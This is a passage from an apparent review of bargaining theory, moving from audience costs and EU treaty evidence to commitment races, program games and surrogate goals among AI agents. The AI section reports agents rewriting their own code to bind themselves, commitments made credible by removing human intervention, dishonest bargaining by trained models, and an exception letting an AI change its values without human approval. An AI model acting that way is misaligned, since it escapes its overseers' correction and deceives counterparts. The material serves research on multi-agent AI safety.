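Each leader does better by making a public demand, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept their demands secret. This is a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the game in which two sides share a gain of 4, where committing was a bad reply to a commitment. Here a leader who stays silent against a public demand loses a lot, while each loses very little if both go public. With δ at 0.9 and equal audience costs, neither leader can lose more than 0.025 compared with secrecy, however high those costs are. They still reach a deal at once because each knows exactly what audience costs the other would face for retreating.

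The outcome can be much worse if the alternative to a deal is war. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), Tarar and Leventoğlu showed that war can occur in equilibrium when both sides use public commitments as leverage, even if neither side is hiding anything about its strength or resolve.

These results depend on voters punishing retreat. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, give one reason voters might do so, which is that in their model the voters' best strategy always includes punishing a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) disputes the common assumption that compromise damages leaders at home, and looks at how leaders can avoid losing approval or reputation. The better they can do this, the closer φ is to zero, and the less leverage a public demand gives them.

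### Evidence from real negotiations

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, was an early attempt to test the theory against history. Lisa Martin and Kathryn Sikkink's 1993 work on American talks with Argentina in the 1970s gives the theory some support. As Johansson recounts in *Negotiations as Usual* (2015), the Carter administration sought human rights improvements in exchange for lifting restrictions on aid, and Congress constrained it. But in the collection's conclusion, Evans found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and rarely gained much when they tried.

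Trade talks between the United States and the European Union make a useful comparison because the two are similar in economic size. Clark and colleagues argue that the EU often did well in these talks because its institutions constrained its negotiators, and they examine the farm negotiations of the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986–1993. They also cite Sophie Meunier's earlier finding that the Kennedy Round of 1963–1967 clearly favoured the Europeans. The Common Market then had only six members and depended on American military protection, so a theory based on size and security would have predicted the opposite. This is good evidence against that theory, but it does not show that domestic constraints were the cause. Clark and colleagues mention negotiating skill and links between issues as other possible influences.

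In *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, König and Slapin (2004) used a more systematic measure. They studied the negotiations for the EU's 1997 Amsterdam treaty, with data on the positions of all 15 member governments. For each policy area, they identified the party in each national parliament whose votes were needed for ratification, and used an opinion survey to estimate how far that party's voters supported European integration. They counted support below one half as a constraint. Finland was the most constrained country on substantive policy, with constraints in five of six areas.

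König and Slapin then put these counts into an alternating-offers model, treating a more constrained country as a more patient one. Finland, with five constraints out of six, got a patience of 0.83, while the European Parliament, which had no other parliament to satisfy, got zero. With these two as the bargainers, the model predicted a treaty 0.70 units from the real one on a map of the governments' positions. Two rival models, in which either the Parliament or the Dutch presidency made a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, were off by 1.24 and 1.43.

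König and Slapin read this as support for the paradox of weakness, but the test is less direct than it looks because they assumed that constraints make a country patient, and patience brings bargaining power in any model of this kind. Only the location of the predicted treaty could count for or against the idea. On institutional and procedural questions, the best prediction from the model with constraints missed by 1.09, slightly more than the rival models' 1.01 and 1.03.

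Denmark's positions were the closest to the final treaty on both kinds of question. Its government was tightly constrained at home, since ratification required either five sixths of the parliament or a referendum, and Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty in 1992. But a government can get what it wants through luck as well as bargaining power, a distinction that Schneider, Finke and Bailer draw from the philosopher Brian Barry in *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010). A government is lucky if the others would have settled near its position anyway. Across 66 EU decisions, they found that the most accurate model took account of how much each government cared about the issue. A government that cares a great deal may hold out just as firmly as one whose parliament has bound it.

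The conjecture did less well in ordinary EU legislation. In *Nash versus Schelling?*, Bailer and Schneider (2006) added domestic constraints to a standard bargaining model, which improved its predictions only slightly. The best version combined institutional and ideological constraints. Versions that relied on ideology alone, or on whether governments had made threats, predicted poorly.

Their opening example is a directive on chocolate. Under pressure from their chocolate makers, the Belgian and French governments delayed a plan to allow vegetable fats other than cocoa butter for years, but the EU eventually allowed the fats. The voting rule is one possible reason the outcome differed from Amsterdam. A treaty needs every government's consent, but a qualified majority can pass much ordinary legislation over a constrained government's objections. Miettinen and Vanberg's contrast between unanimity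 and majority rule is consistent with this explanation.

Johansson interviewed and surveyed officials in the working bodies of the EU Council, where member governments prepare legislation. He compared how often negotiators invoked constraints at home with how much influence they had in the same body. Negotiators from small member states gained no influence by invoking such constraints. This is some evidence against the idea that weakness in general is an advantage, since small states most need another source of power.

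### Feigned constraints and missing failures

Researchers have trouble observing constraints partly because negotiators have an incentive to invent them. Clark and colleagues point out that each side knows this and discounts the other's claims. A leader who has changed his mind can also blame his legislature, which makes a voluntary defection look involuntary.

The Bonn summit shows how misleading the public record can be. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of West Germany's national product and appeared reluctant to the end. Putnam found that Schmidt privately wanted the stimulus and let his partners push him into it, because he could hardly have got it past his opponents at home otherwise. A researcher who coded the public positions would record a German concession, even though Schmidt got the policy he wanted. American officials also sometimes invited foreign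 governments to press them harder on oil imports.

Failed talks often leave no agreement or vote to study. Secret American talks with Iran about trading arms for hostages collapsed as soon as they became public, before any legislature had voted on them. Other negotiations never start because one side expects the other's parliament to reject the result. Putnam predicts that countries with small win-sets will make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in those they make, but researchers who study completed treaties can observe only the harder bargains.

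Studying only signed agreements can make a losing tactic look successful. When Y shrank its win-set, its share of the 100 rose from 50 to 60. If a quarter of such talks then failed, and failure was worth nothing, Y would average only 45 across all talks, but still 60 in the signed agreements.

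## Commitment races among AI agents

An AI agent might be able to bind itself just by rewriting part of its own code, whereas a politician needs a parliament or an attentive public. Some researchers therefore worry about a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before the others do, so all of them commit too early. The best-known statement of this worry is *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), an online essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who described its claims as strong but "weakly held".

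### Why each agent would commit early

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose entirely by expected future consequences as cowards and bullies. Such an agent ignores how its present options came about, so it gives in when someone has made refusing worse for it than giving in, even if they did so to exploit it. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate.

When two AI agents meet, whichever committed first controls the other. An agent that stops to think may have to adapt to a commitment the other has already made, so each commits before it has thought enough. If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, the two commitments may be incompatible, and neither agent can withdraw.

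Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other, not on clock time. Suppose agent A commits on Monday and agent B on Tuesday. If B never learned of A's commitment, B was not effectively second, and their commitments may conflict. If A predicted on Monday what B would do on Tuesday and adapted to it, B was effectively first.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

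The two standards can conflict. Suppose AIs A and B are dividing 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, because A could use all 100 units and B only 50, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has adopted the second standard and B the first, their claims add up to about 117, and each sees the other as demanding more than its fair share.

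Kokotajlo thinks the race is especially dangerous for agents that might become updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation. If the seller in Schelling's house example were updateless, she would respond to the buyer's bet by following the policy that would have served her best before she knew about it. That policy may be never to sell to people who make such bets, since this would discourage them, even if selling for $16,000 is now better for her than no sale. A policy covers every situation the agent might meet, so adopting one means making many commitments at once, more than a real agent can think through beforehand. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself, and later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

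### Which of Schelling's conditions would change

An AI that alters its own code, or hands the negotiation to a successor built to make a single demand, might have a general way to commit itself, which Schelling found people lack. Unlike the house buyer's bet, this commitment would involve no third party who could be bought out. The nearest equivalent is the human who runs the agent and could change the code back.

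*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of interactions among AI systems, points out that some commitments made through AI agents may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene. People who want to make credible threats then have a reason to give up control, which could be disastrous if, for example, a nuclear submarine's warning system raised a false alarm.

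The other side also has to see that an agent is bound. Agents might show each other their code, or use cryptography to prove that they fixed a strategy earlier. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that showing code fails if the other side cannot inspect all the code, or if the owner can modify it after the inspection.

Prediction would be the biggest departure from the cases Schelling described. His shopkeeper avoids the racketeer by never being at home, but an agent that can simulate another may learn of its commitments before they have any contact. Some writers extend this to "acausal" bargaining, in which agents that can never communicate influence each other only through predictions. Nobody knows whether this is possible in practice, and the part of Kokotajlo's argument that depends on it is the most speculative.

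### What current agents can do

Today's language-model agents have few of these powers. A user can often change an agent's instructions, and a rival cannot tell whether a demand is firm by inspecting the agent's neural network. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models took part in 2,160 supply-chain negotiations that varied the buyer's type, the first proposer and the parties' patience. The paper treats the shares they won as behaviour under a common set of prompts, not as a measure of built-in bargaining bias. A rival that knows which model it faces therefore knows little about how firm that model will be.

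An agent's statements are also weak evidence. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), researchers trained language models to get better deals when neither side had full information, and the models became stronger but less honest bargainers. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and produced less total gain than bargaining between untrained agents. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests whether agents make promises without also making the software call that would let them keep those promises.

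Ordinary institutions may bind agents more firmly for now. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to escrow payments and legal contracts, which would work much like the house buyer's bet.

Agents can commit themselves by showing their code only if other agents can read it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They gave language models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models are much better at programming, so they would probably do at least this well.

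Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other, in ten runs of ten rounds each. Agents told to deceive when it helped did not do much better than their opponents. Before writing its program, each agent saw only the code its opponent had used in the previous round, which the opponent could replace. The code showed how the opponent tended to play but did not commit it to anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would race to commit.

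### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Reputation restrains most threats between people. Even a purely forward-looking agent won't give its lunch money to a bully if that would attract more bullies. Kokotajlo replies that AIs could make devastating commitments more easily than people can, and that some of these might be hard to retaliate against. He adds that brutal threats and costly fights happen among humans too, especially where no authority can stop them. His reply is most convincing for rare encounters with very high stakes. Agents that trade every day have more to lose by extorting each other, although a reputation for never backing down can also be a commitment, as it is for Schelling's imaginary firms that never renegotiate.

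A capable agent might also see the danger and wait. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim most of a growing pot or let it grow. Both gain if they wait, but each wants to claim the pot just before the other does. Seeing the danger doesn't remove that incentive, and an agent may have to decide whether to commit while it is still too inexperienced to see the danger.

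Many people who discuss the problem propose a policy under which an agent does not reward commitments made to exploit it. Suppose the agent considers 50 of 100 units fair, and its opponent demands 80. The agent accepts with a probability just below 5/8 and otherwise refuses, leaving both with nothing. The opponent then gets just under 50 on average, so it would have done better to ask for half. An agent that weighs only future consequences could not follow this policy, because once the opponent has demanded 80, accepting 20 is better than getting nothing.

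Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, examined this policy in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). The policy deters only opponents who take it into account. An opponent that expects most others to give in may fix its demand at 80 without checking the other agent's policy, and then more than three eighths of its encounters with the fair agent end with no deal. The fair agent can hardly be sure that others will adapt to its demands, since it has refused to adapt to theirs. But the policy becomes more effective as more agents adopt it, because an unconditional demand benefits an agent only if enough opponents yield.

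DiGiovanni makes a similar point about updateless agents. Updatelessness could save an agent from a commitment it made only because it had overlooked another idea of fairness. But if two updateless agents protect their bargaining power by ignoring what they know of each other's demands, they choose as blindly as the people whose vows cross in the post.

Knight Lee took the optimistic side in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He argued that there is no real time pressure, because an agent only needs to commit before it simulates the other side, and it can delay that simulation for as long as it likes. Each side then chooses its demand without knowing the other's, so the remaining task is to keep a small overlap between the demands from causing a disaster.

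Lee's solution is a graduated punishment. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves over, plus half a unit for every unit by which it falls short of that demand. If both demand d out of 100, and d is a little above 50, each ends up with an amount x that satisfies

x = (100 − d) − ½(d − x), or x = 200 − 3d.

In Lee's example, two agents who each demand 51 out of 100 get 47 each, because together they lose three times the amount by which their demands exceed 100. By the same rule, if both demand 60, each gets only 20. Lee expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands too well for this to happen.

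Within days of posting the argument, Lee found what he called a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could do better by making an exception for stubborn opponents that bound themselves before they could have known about the exception. The agent gains something by yielding to them, and doing so does not encourage them, since they did not know. But if agents reason this way, they benefit from blind stubbornness after all, and the race may return. Lee still thinks his scheme might keep small overlaps from escalating.

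In a 2023 essay, DiGiovanni gives a more general reason to doubt that intelligence is enough to avoid conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and more capable agents can build better tools for achieving it. In bargaining, however, the sides disagree about which deal to aim for. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may settle on different methods, each sensible in its own setting. Agents may also acquire dangerous power before they are very good at bargaining. DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but claims that the usual arguments do not justify confidence in this.

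### Commitments that depend on the other side's code

An agent can make its commitment conditional on the other agent's program. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) cites a program that McAfee described in 1984. The program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If both submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

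An exact match is a fragile test, so some programs instead cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs, some written by hand and others by an AI agent, of what happens in every pairing of eight small programs. Agents could therefore verify simple commitments of this kind, although a large neural network is far harder to analyse.

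Conditional programs do not settle who gets the better deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each assistant may expect the other to run a program that insists on its preferred slot unless its opponent insists unconditionally. The best response to that program is to insist unconditionally. If both assistants do so, the meeting never happens, even though each could read the other's code.

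### Fighting a simulated war

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. It doesn't resolve the agents' disagreement about fairness, but it makes the resulting conflict less harmful. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016.

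Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units. A war with even odds would destroy 40 of them and give the winner the other 60, so each expects 30. If they agree to be bound by a simulated war with the same odds, the winner gets all 100 and each expects 50. This works only if they agree on the odds and the loser honours the result. Agreeing on the odds may be difficult if each suspects the other of exaggerating its strength.

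Because a simulated war is less destructive, it may also change what the two sides demand. Suppose B will certainly accept an even split, but gives in to a demand for 65 only half the time. If the war would be real, demanding 65 gets A an average of 47.5 (the mean of 65 and 30), so A prefers the even split. If the war would be simulated, the same demand gets A an average of 57.5. If A then raises its demand and B still gives in half the time, B averages 42.5, less than the 50 it would get without the simulation. B can foresee this and refuse to take part. The scheme is safe only if both sides keep bargaining as though the war would be real.

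DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives two ways to make this condition precise. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the scheme. Foreknowledge independence adds the requirement that these demands match what the agent would have chosen had it known in advance that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its opponent joins meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the opponent would stay out. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second condition is necessary.

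The 2024 paper shows when agents would choose such schemes. Each program has a default way of bargaining and, if the defaults lead to a wasteful outcome, proposes one that is better for everyone. If agents are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each is at least as well off using such a program. They may still propose different improvements and end up back in the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting programs offer whole sets of acceptable outcomes. Under further assumptions about beliefs, each side is then guaranteed at least what it would get from its least favourite efficient deal.

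In the scheduling example, that guarantee is worth 1 to each side, compared with nothing if they miss the meeting. In the dispute over 100 units, it is worth nothing, because one efficient deal gives everything to the other side. Even a real war would leave each side with an expected 30. The theorem therefore rules out conflicts that are worse than surrender, but it does not guarantee agents the outcome of the simulated war.

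In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni notes that the result still assumes agents commit independently of each other, so it does not yet cover an agent that broadcasts its commitment early to influence the others. It also requires that agents be able to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in different circumstances. He adds that one of the 2024 algorithms needs reworking because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

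A surrogate goal may be easier to verify. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can give his AI agent a surrogate goal by making it treat a threat by Alice to burn her own $100 as equally bad. Alice can then make that threat instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if she carries it out. This works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent cares about the burned money.

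*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to give language models this goal, using 101 threat scenarios. Simply instructing a model to adopt it worked poorly. Further training on examples and a three-step procedure both worked much better, and about equally well. In the procedure, a model detects the harmless threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh session. That session leaves out the fact that the threat is harmless, which might otherwise make the model less likely to give in. The procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and the whole study tested only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would believe it.

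Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, so developers could rule them out by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that prohibits its AI from changing its own values without human approval. The rule is a sensible precaution, but if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for that case.
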